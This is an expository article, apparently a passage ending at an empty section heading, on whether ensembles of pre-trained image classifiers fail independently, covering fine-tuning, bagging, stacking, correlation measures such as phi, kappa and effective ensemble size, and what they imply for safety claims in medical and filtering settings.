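# Whether ensembling pre-trained image classifiers makes their errors independent, and what follows for safety evaluation

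## Pre-trained image classifiers, ensembles and the question of shared errors

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and developers usually build one by adapting a network already trained on a large image collection. Many developers adapt several networks and combine their predictions into one answer. The combination is called an ensemble, and each network in it is a member. An ensemble tends to label more images correctly than its average member does. This higher accuracy does not show that the members fail independently of one another, and some safety claims depend on whether they do.

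The question comes up wherever a wrong label can do harm. In medicine, classifiers look for signs of cancer in skin photographs and tissue samples. In driving, perception software has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Online platforms use classifiers to filter out violent or abusive images. If any one filter can block an image, a harmful image gets through only when every filter misses it.

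In such settings, the kind of error matters as well as the number. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained a network to recognise 37 breeds of cat and dog. It named the right breed in 76.9% of 18,500 test photographs. In 1,843 photographs it mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat, which is a much stranger mistake than confusing two breeds of dog. The accuracy figure counts both mistakes equally. In the study's medical example, the corresponding error is labelling a malignant growth as benign.

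### Adapting a pre-trained network

A neural network contains millions of numerical weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match the labels on example images. Pre-training is a first round of training on a large general collection, often ImageNet, which holds more than a million labelled photographs of everyday objects and animals. It produces a checkpoint, a saved set of weights from which further training can start. Medical developers rely on ImageNet checkpoints because labelled medical images are scarce, as Kršul, Vičević and colleagues explain in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* (2026). Checkpoints trained on radiology collections also exist, but it is unclear when they work better.

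Most of a pre-trained network is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The final part turns those features into a category. ImageNet's categories are useless for diagnosing skin lesions, so the developer replaces the final part with a new one. How the developer treats the encoder depends on the method.

To fine-tune a pre-trained network, a developer continues training its weights on images from the new task. In *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation*, Sravani and Koppu (2026) fine-tuned three networks with different designs (EfficientNet-B3, ResNet101 and DenseNet201). They gave each network new final layers for classifying seven kinds of skin lesion, then trained all the layers. They reasoned that a network trained on ImageNet already responds to edges, textures and colour patterns,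 which also help to tell lesions apart, and that fine-tuning adapts the rest.

The alternative is to freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier on top of it, called a readout. *FOCUS* (2026), a comparison of encoders on retinal images, uses a typical set-up. It passes each image x through a frozen encoder f to get the features z = f(x). A logistic regression then computes a score s = σ(w·z + b), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Training changes only w and b. Researchers often call this method linear probing.

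A readout takes little compute to train, but it can use only the features the encoder supplies. The survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that a network adapted this way cannot adjust its internal representations to unfamiliar kinds of image, and that good results on clean benchmarks may overstate its robustness. There are also intermediate methods, such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. *BrainDINO* (2026), a study of an encoder for brain scans, compares a frozen encoder with full fine-tuning on the same data, using 10% and then all of the labelled examples.

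Classifiers that use the same frozen encoder can share errors. Suppose the encoder gives a malignant lesion and a benign one the same features. Every readout on that encoder must then give both lesions the same label, and so must get one of them wrong. Ten such readouts would all be unable to tell the two lesions apart.

### Making members and combining them

Three methods of building ensembles recur in the literature.

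In bagging, each member trains on its own random resample of the training data, so some images appear several times and others not at all. The ensemble then combines the members' predictions by voting or averaging.

Prediction averaging computes the mean of the probabilities that the ensemble's members assign to each category, sometimes weighting some members more than others. The ensemble's answer is the category with the highest mean.

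Stacking trains a second model that takes the members' predictions as input and gives the final label. The second model can learn, for instance, to rely on one member for moles and on another for everything else.

Bagging includes a method for making the ensemble's members, whereas averaging and stacking start from members that are already finished. For each test image, a network's error indicator is a 0 or a 1 that records whether the network classified the image correctly. The correlation between two networks' errors is calculated from their error indicators across the test set. A combination rule cannot change this correlation, because it combines the networks' predictions into a new one without altering the originals. Whether the members' errors are correlated therefore depends on how developers make the members, while the combination rule determines how much use the ensemble makes of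 the differences that remain.

Sarkar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Transfer Learning for Image Classification*, combined the same three pre-trained networks in several ways. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the best single network reached 74.84% accuracy. Averaging the three raised this to 79.19%, and stacking raised it to 80.75%. The 1.56-point difference between averaging and stacking came entirely from the combination rule, since the three networks made the same errors in both cases. The choice of rule can also make very little difference. In *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification*, five different second-stage models used the same networks' predictions, and their accuracies ranged only from 97.16% to 97.33%.

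### Why independence is tempting

The eye-disease review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* gives the usual argument for ensembles, which is that different networks may make different errors, and combining them can make up for the weaknesses of each. If the errors were fully independent, the benefit would be very large.

Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 1% of a million images, or 10,000 images each. If their errors are independent, the second classifier is as likely to be wrong on an image the first got wrong as on any other. It would then be wrong on 1% of the first one's 10,000 errors, so both would be wrong on 100 images, or 0.01% of the total. If they instead err on the same images, both are wrong on 10,000, or 1%. Shared errors are 100 times as common in the second case, even though each classifier is 99% accurate in both. Adding a third classifier of the same accuracy widens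 the gap, because all three would be wrong on one image in a million if their errors were independent, but still on one in a hundred if their errors were identical.

Multiplying error rates is appealing partly because it requires less test data. A developer can measure a 1% error rate with a modest test set, and multiplying two such rates gives 0.01%, which would take far more images to confirm directly.

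There are good reasons to doubt that the classifiers' error rates can simply be multiplied. Some images are blurred or ambiguous and would be hard for any classifier. Developers also use the same public data and pre-trained networks. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) argue in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* that a defect in a shared pre-trained network is likely to pass to every classifier built from it. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a ten-category collection of photographs, two small image networks of different depth made strongly correlated errors. The researchers trained these networks on only 2,000 images and did not aim for high accuracy, so the result illustrates the effect but does not show how strong it would be in a serious system.

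Larger models show the same tendency. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families, whereas independent errors would have a correlation of about zero. The paper estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Answering questions about images is a different task from classifying them, so these numbers do not apply directly to image classifiers. Still, the correlation across families is a reason not to assume that models from different families fail independently.

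### Accuracy, correlation and safety claims

Three questions about an ensemble need separate answers: whether the combined classifier is more accurate, whether its members' errors are less correlated, and whether a safety claim can assume that those errors are independent. Discussions of ensembles often conflate them.

Two ensembles can have the same accuracy figures even if their members' errors overlap to different degrees. In an invented example, three classifiers sort 1,000 images into two categories by majority vote, and each is wrong on 30 images. In one version, all three are wrong on the same 10 images, and each makes its other 20 errors alone. In another, exactly two are wrong on each of 10 images, and every other error is made by one classifier alone. The majority is wrong on 10 images in both versions, so accuracy rises from 97% for each classifier to 99% for the vote, although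 the errors overlap much more in the first version.

Real classifiers show a similar gap between the two quantities. *LE-GDA* (2026) builds ensembles on the frozen features of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images paired with text, and compares their classifiers' errors with those of a standard classifier on CLIP's final features. With one version of CLIP, a classifier from the ensemble and the standard one were both wrong 4.87 times as often (the median ratio) as they would be if their errors were independent. For a control group, made by changing only one setting of the standard classifier, the ratio was 6.90. The ensemble's classifiers therefore made somewhat different errors, but far from independent ones. Across the experiments, less overlap did not reliably go with a larger gain in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.221, which could easily arise by chance (p = 0.173).

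The ratio is hard to interpret without the error rates, because its maximum depends on them. Two classifiers that are wrong on the same 20% of images have a ratio of 5, while two that are wrong on the same 1% have a ratio of 100.

A safety claim requires more than a reduction in shared errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design for autonomous systems in which a separate safety layer guards against failures of the machine-learning layer. In an earlier design, the safety layer was assumed never to fail. The new design lets the safety layer use information from the machine-learning layer, and a theorem shows that the original guarantee still holds if that information comes from functions that fail independently of the function being guarded. The theorem assumes this independence, so its proof is not evidence for it. Evidence that two classifiers adapted from ImageNet networks fail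 independently would have to come from their errors on the kinds of images the system will encounter in use, not from a table of their accuracies.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Ensembles of pre-trained classifiers were common in the 2025 MIDOG competition, but their scores provide little information about shared errors. One task was to sort images of dividing tumour cells into normal and atypical, a distinction that may help doctors judge how aggressive a cancer is. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost no team trained a network from scratch. Of the 20 ranked teams, ten fine-tuned existing networks and seven used LoRA. Twelve submitted ensembles, which had between four and five members on average.

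After the competition, the organisers re-ran eight of the ensembles with one member at a time. The full ensembles beat the average of their members by 1.3 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of normal and atypical cells labelled correctly. This tests ensembling fairly because everything else stayed the same, but it does not compare the ensemble with its best member. The winning entry used a single network and scored 0.908, ahead of a three-member ensemble at 0.901. A stacked entry near the bottom, which *Team Westwood Solution for MIDOG 2025 Challenge* (2025) describes as a random forest over three networks, scored 0.824, against 0.827 for the organisers' own single network.

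Aubreville and colleagues do not report how often the members of an ensemble mislabelled the same cells. The median score across all teams was lowest on lymphoma in cats, mainly because the classifiers missed atypical cells. This hints at shared errors, but the teams may have missed different cells within that tumour type.

Sravani and Koppu evaluated a skin-lesion ensemble on 1,103 images. Its three fine-tuned networks scored 95.38%, 94.92% and 94.74%, which correspond to 51, 56 and 58 errors. A weighted average of their predictions scored 96.37%, or 40 errors. (The same images were used to choose which version of the networks to keep, so all four figures may overstate accuracy.) If the networks' errors were independent, two or more networks would be wrong together on only about eight images. Most of the ensemble's 40 errors would then have to come from images on which one confident, mistaken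 network outweighed two correct ones. This is possible because two of the networks each have 40% of the weight, but greater overlap between the networks' errors is the more likely explanation. The four accuracies don't show how much the errors overlapped, since they are compatible with any number from 0 to 51 images on which all three networks were wrong.

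## Measuring how often classifiers fail together

To measure how much two classifiers' errors overlap, researchers run both on the same labelled images and sort the images into four groups: both classifiers wrong, only the first wrong, only the second wrong, and both right. The common measures of shared failure for a pair depend only on the sizes of these groups.

In this example, classifiers A and B label the same 1,000 images. Each mislabels 100 of them, including 60 that both mislabel.

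| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **A right** | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

### Measures from the table

The joint failure rate is the share of images that both classifiers get wrong. Here it is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If the errors were independent, the joint failure rate would be the product of the two error rates, 10% × 10% = 1%. A and B therefore fail together six times as often as independent classifiers would.

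Error inconsistency is the share of images on which exactly one of the two classifiers is right. That happens on 40 + 40 = 80 images, or 8%. For independent classifiers with these error rates, it would be 18%. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, call the joint failure rate the "double-fault measure" and error inconsistency the "disagreement measure". Both names are still in use.

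The error correlation φ is the Pearson correlation of the two classifiers' error indicators, which are 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let a be the number of images both get wrong, b and c the numbers that only A and only B get wrong, and d the number both get right. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)].

In the example, the numerator is 60 × 860 − 40 × 40 = 50,000 and the denominator is 90,000, so φ = 0.56. φ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. When both classifiers have the same error rate p, the joint failure rate is p² + φp(1 − p), which is 6% here.

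Cohen's κ compares how often two classifiers agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent. A and B agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 92% of the images. Two independent classifiers, each with 90% accuracy, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The observed agreement is 10 points higher, out of a possible 18, so κ = 10/18 = 0.56. κ equals φ when the error rates are equal and is closer to zero than φ when they differ.

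Yule's Q has the same numerator as φ but divides it by ad + bc, which gives 50,000/53,200 = 0.94 in the example. Q is always at least as far from zero as φ, so a Q of 0.94 and a φ of 0.56 can describe the same pair of classifiers.

The effective ensemble size is the number of uncorrelated classifiers that would give the same variance in the share of members that are wrong on an image. If M classifiers have error indicators with the same variance v and the same correlation ρ between every pair, that share has variance v[1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M. For n uncorrelated classifiers, it would have variance v/n. The two variances are equal when n = M/[1 + (M − 1)ρ], which is the effective size. For A and B, it is 2/1.56 = 1.29. Ten classifiers with the same correlation would have an effective size of only 1.67, and adding more could not raise it above 1/ρ, which is 1.8.

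### What each measure leaves out

How much a given φ increases joint failures depends on the classifiers' accuracy. With φ = 0.56 and error rates of 30%, two classifiers fail together about 2.3 times as often as independent ones would. With the same φ and error rates of 1%, they fail together 56 times as often. At that error rate, even a φ of 0.05, which most readers would consider negligible, makes joint failures six times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

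When accuracies differ, the maximum φ is also below 1. Suppose a better classifier, C, replaces B. C is wrong on only 20 images, but A is wrong on all 20 of them. A then gives no protection against C's errors, and the joint failure rate equals C's error rate of 2%. Yet φ is only 0.43 and κ only 0.31, the highest values that error rates of 10% and 2% allow. In general, if p is the higher error rate and q the lower, φ cannot exceed √[q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q))].

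| Measure | A and B, independent errors | A and B, 60 shared errors | A and C, all of C's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Error inconsistency | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| φ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| κ | 0 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Yule's Q | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Effective ensemble size | 2 | 1.29 | 1.40 |

Error inconsistency is the percentage of images that exactly one classifier in a pair gets right, so it leaves out the images that both get wrong. It is 8% for both pairs with shared errors, although one pair fails together three times as often as the other.

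Q does reach 1 for A and C, because C is never wrong alone. But Q is often so close to 1 that it barely separates strong dependence from very strong dependence. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that outline structures in medical images. On pictures of polyps, φ was 0.29 higher for pairs built on the same pre-trained checkpoint or release than for other pairs. Q was only 0.07 higher, probably because it was high for both groups.

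None of these measures records which wrong label a classifier chose. If A and B both mistake a husky for a wolf, their answers match and the user gets no warning, but if one answers "wolf" and the other "fox", the mismatch could prompt a human to check. In the example, A and B must give different labels on the 80 images where only one is right, and may also do so on any of the 60 where both are wrong. Their labels therefore differ on between 8% and 14% of images. This uncertainty doesn't arise with only two categories, because two wrong answers always match. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) mentions a variant of κ, developed for language models, that compares the answers themselves.

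Pairwise measures also don't determine how larger ensembles behave. In a two-category task, a third classifier could join A and B, also wrong on 100 images and sharing 60 errors with each of them. Every pair would have φ = 0.56, and the effective size would be 1.42, but all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 20 to 60 images. If they are all wrong on 60, a majority vote is wrong on only those 60. If they are all wrong on 20, exactly two are wrong on another 120, so the vote is wrong on 140, which is worse than any single member. Which case is better depends on how the system combines the classifiers. Three filters that can each block an image fail less often with 20 errors common to all three (2% against 6%), while a majority vote fails less often with 60 (6% against 14%).

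For the same reason, the effective ensemble size cannot be used as an exponent when calculating failure rates. With error rates of 1% and φ = 0.56, raising 1% to the power 1.29 gives about 0.27%, but the true joint failure rate is 0.56%. Choi and colleagues therefore describe the effective size as an equivalence of variance, not a count of independent models.

### Diversity measures and ensemble accuracy

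Developers who want a more accurate ensemble often look for members with diverse errors. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether ten measures of diversity, including φ, Q, the joint failure rate and error inconsistency, could predict how much more accurate an ensemble's majority vote would be than its best member.

They first simulated teams of three, five or nine classifiers in which all members had about the same accuracy and all pairs had about the same Q. Every measure predicted the gain well for these teams, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in absolute value. They then listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 items, allowing some pairs to overlap more than others. For most of the measures, the rank correlation with the vote's accuracy fell to 0.52. One team had an average φ of −0.06, which should have helped, but its vote was right on only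 17 items, one fewer than each member.

The link was weaker still for real classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to label breast tissue samples benign or malignant. Each classifier used a different subset of ten measurements taken from images of the cells. The rank correlations between the diversity measures and the gain from voting ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value, too low to help in choosing a team. They also applied bagging to two other data sets, one of speech sounds and one of artificial points, and again found mostly weak links.

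There were exceptions, such as bagged neural networks on the speech data, where the joint failure rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with the accuracy of the vote. A related study by Shipp and Kuncheva, which compared ten measures with ten combination methods, suggests why. Only the joint failure rate and a measure based on how many members get each item right correlated reasonably well with majority voting, and both indirectly include accuracy. If a team's members make few errors, they also have few joint errors, even when those errors overlap heavily.

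These experiments are limited evidence about modern image classifiers, because the breast-tissue teams used simple statistical models and voting improved so little on the best member that there was not much gain to predict. The simulated results would hold for any kind of classifier, because they follow from the arithmetic of right and wrong answers. The CLIP ensembles in *LE-GDA* showed a similarly weak link between overlap and gain. A low average correlation therefore does not guarantee an accurate ensemble.

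### Error consistency

Researchers who compare networks with human vision use κ for a different purpose. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether two systems recognise objects in the same way. Systems that do should find the same images hard, so the researchers calculated κ from right and wrong answers, as in the table above, and called the result error consistency.

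Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate classifiers agree on most images whether or not their errors overlap. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two classifiers with 95% accuracy. Even if they never err on the same image, they are both right on 90% of images. Independent errors would raise agreement only to 90.5%. This also means that κ cannot fall far below zero for accurate classifiers. At 95% accuracy, its lowest possible value is about −0.05.

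The 2020 study compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet. The highest κ, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on a set of 160 line drawings. These two networks have very different depths and internal connections. On another set, in which an object's outline suggested one category and its texture another, κ averaged 0.33 between pairs of people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ensembles of such networks might work less well than developers hoped. Their images were deliberately unusual, so these values may not hold for ordinary photographs.

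Klein and colleagues interpret κ using a model in which classifier B copies A's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the images, and is right or wrong independently on the rest, with its original accuracy. They prove that κ equals the share copied when A and B are equally accurate, so a κ of 0.56 is what would result if B copied A on 56% of the images. When the accuracies differ, κ equals the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch, so a low κ may reflect different accuracies as much as different errors. κ is 0 if only one classifier makes errors, and undefined if neither does.

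### How few joint failures a test set contains

An estimate of shared failure depends on the images that at least one classifier gets wrong, and accurate classifiers get few images wrong. Two classifiers with 99% accuracy would each make about ten errors on 1,000 test images. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be 0.1, so most test sets of this size would contain none. A single shared error would raise φ from −0.01 to 0.09 and the joint failure rate from zero to ten times the rate expected under independence. Each additional shared error would raise φ by another 0.10.

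Finding no shared errors in such a test is weak evidence of independence. By the usual statistical bound, zero joint failures in 1,000 images is compatible with a true joint failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which is 30 times the 0.01% expected from independent errors and corresponds to a φ of almost 0.3. If the classifiers make ten errors each and share five of them, φ is 0.49, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.2 to 0.8. For A and B, which share 60 errors, the interval is much narrower, about 0.47 to 0.64.

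Klein and colleagues calculate such intervals by bootstrapping. They randomly draw as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, keeping the two classifiers' results for each image together. They then recalculate κ, repeat the process many times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the values. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and wider for classifiers with very high or very low accuracy. With few images and high accuracy, the estimates were also too low on average. Some samples included no errors by one of the classifiers, which sets κ to 0.

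Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 52 image networks from the 2021 study and confirmed that people resemble one another more than the networks resemble people. But each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many reported differences between networks could be due to chance.

They recommend testing each classifier on at least 1,000 images, with accuracy near 75% and never above 90%. Researchers who compare networks with people can choose harder images to meet these conditions. A safety evaluation, however, has to use images like those the system will encounter, and a useful classifier may be right on 99% of them. The evaluation therefore needs many more images to produce the same number of errors.

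Choi and colleagues dealt with the shortage in two ways. They counted roughly the worst third of all results as failures, which gave them enough failures to analyze but captured mediocre performance more than rare, serious errors. They also reported an effective size only for ensembles in which every member had at least five failures and five successes. On one task with 95 eye images, five of the 44 trained networks missed this minimum, which ruled out 43% of the possible four-member ensembles. Two of the networks never failed, so their κ with any network that did fail was 0 by construction, which could be mistaken for evidence of independence.

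Related images reduce the amount of evidence further. One task used 3,365 brain-scan slices from only 146 patients, and slices from the same patient resemble each other. The researchers estimated how much more strongly scores were correlated between networks sharing a checkpoint or release than between other networks. The 95% interval for this difference was 0.026 wide when they resampled individual slices and 0.092 wide when they resampled whole patients. Resampling slices treats them as separate evidence, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

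Some published figures use other coefficients. Li and colleagues report φ_K for their image classifiers, calculated on 500 test images per data set. Despite its name, φ_K is a different coefficient from φ, and their values are not interchangeable.

### The choice of baseline

φ, κ and Q all compare the observed overlap with what independent classifiers of the same accuracy would produce. This baseline treats every image as equally hard. If some images are harder than others, classifiers can share many errors without having any flaw in common.

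The original table shows how far this can go. Suppose 167 of the 1,000 images are blurred. A and B are each wrong on 60% of the blurred images, independently of one another, and always right on the rest. Each then makes about 100 errors, and they share about 60% × 60% × 167 = 60 of them. The result is the same table as before, with the same φ of 0.56, although among the blurred images the errors are independent. The table alone cannot distinguish this situation from one in which A and B have inherited the same defect. (Reliability engineers have long applied similar reasoning to separately written programs.)

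Differences in difficulty matter for real images. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared networks on ImageNet and found many images that all of the networks got right or all got wrong. According to the study, this split explains much of the networks' similarity, and differences between networks matter more on images of intermediate difficulty.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much the baseline can change a conclusion. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the probability that each model answers each question correctly. This probability is Φ(aθ + d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the model's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, and a reflects how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones. They subtracted this probability from each actual result (1 for correct,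 0 for incorrect) and correlated the remainders between models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more than ability and difficulty can explain.

The data were answers from 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and from 451 models to 11,994 harder ones. When the baseline accounted only for model ability, the models appeared strongly correlated. When it also accounted for question difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

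That result does not show that the models err independently, because the difficulty estimates came from the same models. If they all get a question wrong because of a shared weakness, the question looks hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with 57 models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and were likely to behave alike. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the forests alone, almost no correlation remained among them. As they added other types of model, the estimated correlation among the same forests rose. Some of the added models succeeded where the forests failed, so question difficulty no longer explained those failures.

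A flexible enough baseline can explain any overlap in errors. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of shared errors among m models, one can sort the items into at most 2^m types so that the models err independently within each type. For two classifiers, these types can be the four cells of the table. Images in the "both wrong" cell then form a type that both classifiers are certain to get wrong, which leaves no correlation to explain. The researchers therefore recommend deciding in advance which sources of agreement a baseline should allow for, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

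The theorem concerns right and wrong answers of any kind, so it applies to image classifiers too. The size of the reductions does not carry over, because it depends on the particular questions and language models. The warning about similar models is especially relevant to ensembles of pre-trained networks. If five networks from one checkpoint all mislabel a certain kind of lesion, a difficulty score based on those five would rate that kind of lesion as hard, and the results would not show the effect of the shared checkpoint.

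One alternative is to estimate an image's difficulty from people's responses. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that difficulty scores based on classifiers' confidence or agreement closely tracked classifiers' accuracy, but tracked people's accuracy much less. Scores based on how long people took to label an image, or how often they agreed, were related to the accuracy of both. Part of the difficulty for classifiers is therefore specific to them, and a baseline built from their results would attribute that part to the images.

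Difficulty can also be estimated from unrelated networks. Choi and colleagues divided eight families of pre-trained encoders into two groups of four, in all 70 possible ways. They used one group's average score to measure how hard each medical image was, then adjusted the other group's scores for that difficulty. In every division, pairs sharing a checkpoint or release remained more strongly correlated than other pairs, and the adjustment increased the average difference on all five tasks. Image difficulty, at least as measured this way, therefore does not explain the extra similarity. The check was exploratory and tested networks on outlining structures rather than assigning labels. It also does not establish how much of the correlation between different families comes from difficulty.

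The baseline matters for explaining shared errors because the remedy depends on the cause. If both classifiers fail on blurred images, a sharper camera may help more than a third network. If they fail because both were built from the same checkpoint, a network built from a different one may help.

The joint failure rate needs no baseline. If A and B are the only two filters on a platform and both miss the same 6% of harmful images, then that 6% gets through, whatever the cause. But the rate depends on which images the system receives. If the share of blurred images in the example doubled from one in six to one in three, the joint failure rate would double to 12%, while φ would fall from 0.56 to 0.50.

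## Ensembles built from one pre-trained checkpoint

A developer with only one pre-trained checkpoint can still train several ensemble members from it by varying the training runs. Bagging changes the training images, while re-seeding keeps the images and changes the random choices in training, such as the order of the images. Both methods take little compute because neither needs new pre-training. However, the members still tend to share most of their errors, for reasons that depend on whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned.

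### What a bootstrap sample contains

In bagging, each ensemble member trains on its own bootstrap sample. To make one from a training set of N images, the developer draws N images at random, putting each one back before drawing the next.

A single draw misses a particular image with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. For large N this is close to 1/e, or 0.37. A bootstrap sample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct images, and repeats fill the remaining places. Two samples both contain a particular image with probability 0.63 × 0.63, so they share about 40% of the full set.

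With 1,000 training images, each of two members would see about 632. They would share about 400, and each would see about 232 that the other did not. About 135 would be in neither sample. A developer can test both members on those 135 images and estimate their joint failure rate without setting aside more data. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, used left-out images this way when choosing how much weight to give each member.

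Bagging trains each member on less information. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) explains that a classifier trained on a bootstrap sample may make more errors than one trained on all the data. Bagging helps only if the members' errors differ enough to make up for this.

### Decision trees and deep networks

The statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced bagging in the 1990s, showed that it works for "unstable" learning methods, in which a small change to the training data causes a large change in the predictions. A decision tree, for example, classifies an item through a series of questions, each of which depends on the earlier answers. If a few different training items change the first question, all the later ones can change too. Two bagged trees can therefore make quite different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. A standard tree-building procedure also gives the same tree every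 time it runs on the same data, so averaging would have no effect without resampling.

Breiman counted neural networks as unstable too, but deep networks have another source of variety. Training usually starts from random weights and can end in many different solutions, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) argued that bagging helps when a learning method has no randomness of its own, but can harm a network because it leaves out 37% of the distinct training examples. Bagging made results worse in their experiments. They instead trained every member on all the data, starting from different random weights, a method now known as a deep ensemble.

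Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) had already compared the two methods on image classification in *Why M Heads are Better than One*. They also reported how often at least one member was right. Subtracting that figure from 100% gives the joint failure rate, which is how often every member was wrong.

| Task and number of members | Single network, accuracy | Re-seeded ensemble, accuracy | Bagged ensemble, accuracy | Re-seeded, all members wrong | Bagged, all members wrong |
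|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 77.1% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 60.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| ImageNet, first design, 5 | 56.8% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, second design, 5 | 58.9% | 64.1% | 55.0% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Bagging gave lower accuracy than re-seeding on every task, and in one case the bagged ensemble did worse than a single network. Bagging also did not reduce joint failures. On CIFAR-10, all four members were wrong on about 10% of the images under both methods. Four networks with 77.1% accuracy and independent errors would all be wrong on 0.3%.

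The bagged members in this comparison all started from the same random weights. When Lee and colleagues also gave them different starting weights, accuracy improved on two of the four tasks but stayed below that of re-seeding alone on all four.

To find out why bagging hurt, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the full set, with no repeats. Accuracy fell about as much as it had with bagging, so the main cause was the missing images. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the number of distinct images and still found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler methods. This is probably because random starts already provide most of the variety that resampling would add.

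Those networks were small by current standards, but later experiments with larger ones gave the same result. Hauptvogel and Igel found that bagging lowered accuracy in every experiment they ran. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of an ensemble of 110-layer networks fell from 79.3% to 77.1%. On retinal photographs, which the networks classified by whether diabetic eye disease threatened the patient's sight, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 89.4%, even though the training set had 35,126 images. Hauptvogel and Igel assumed that the bagged networks were more diverse but did not report how much the networks' errors overlapped.

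### How much a change of training data adds

Bagging both removes training images and changes the relative importance of those that remain. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, isolated the second effect by giving every training image a random weight, so that some counted for more than others but none was removed. For each set of weights, they trained several networks from different random seeds. This let them separate the differences in predictions due to the seeds from those due to reweighting the images.

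Their measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many categories and zero when it puts all of it on one. The measure is zero if all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge.

The resampling part was on average 0.21 times as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 times on ImageNet. Changing the data therefore adds variety, but less than changing the seed. The measure also counts differences in confidence that don't change the predicted label, so it does not measure how many errors the networks share.

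Choi and colleagues measured shared failures more directly, in a control experiment with nnU-Net, a system that configures and trains networks to outline structures in medical images. The networks outlined the optic cup, a hollow at the head of the optic nerve. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the training images into five parts, called folds, and trains each network on four of them. Two networks that leave out different folds share 60% of the full set, compared with 40% for two bootstrap samples.

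Choi and colleagues trained two networks per fold from different seeds and scored all ten on the same 95 retinal photographs by how well each outline matched the experts'. The correlation between two networks' scores averaged 0.825 when they were trained on the same images and 0.758 when different folds were left out of their training, a difference with a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.119. Training on different images therefore made the networks' scores slightly less correlated.

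Five networks, each trained on a different fold, had an effective ensemble size of only 1.26 when roughly the lowest third of the scores were again counted as failures. This corresponds to an average φ of about 0.74. In a similar experiment on three-dimensional heart scans, score correlations were 0.957 within folds and 0.894 across them.

These are outlining tasks, and nnU-Net normally starts from random weights, so a shared checkpoint does not explain the overlap in errors. The networks had the same design and training procedure and mostly the same training images, and they had trouble with mostly the same test images. A developer could further reduce the overlap in training data by training members on separate halves of the set, but each member would then have even fewer images to learn from.

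### Readouts on a frozen encoder

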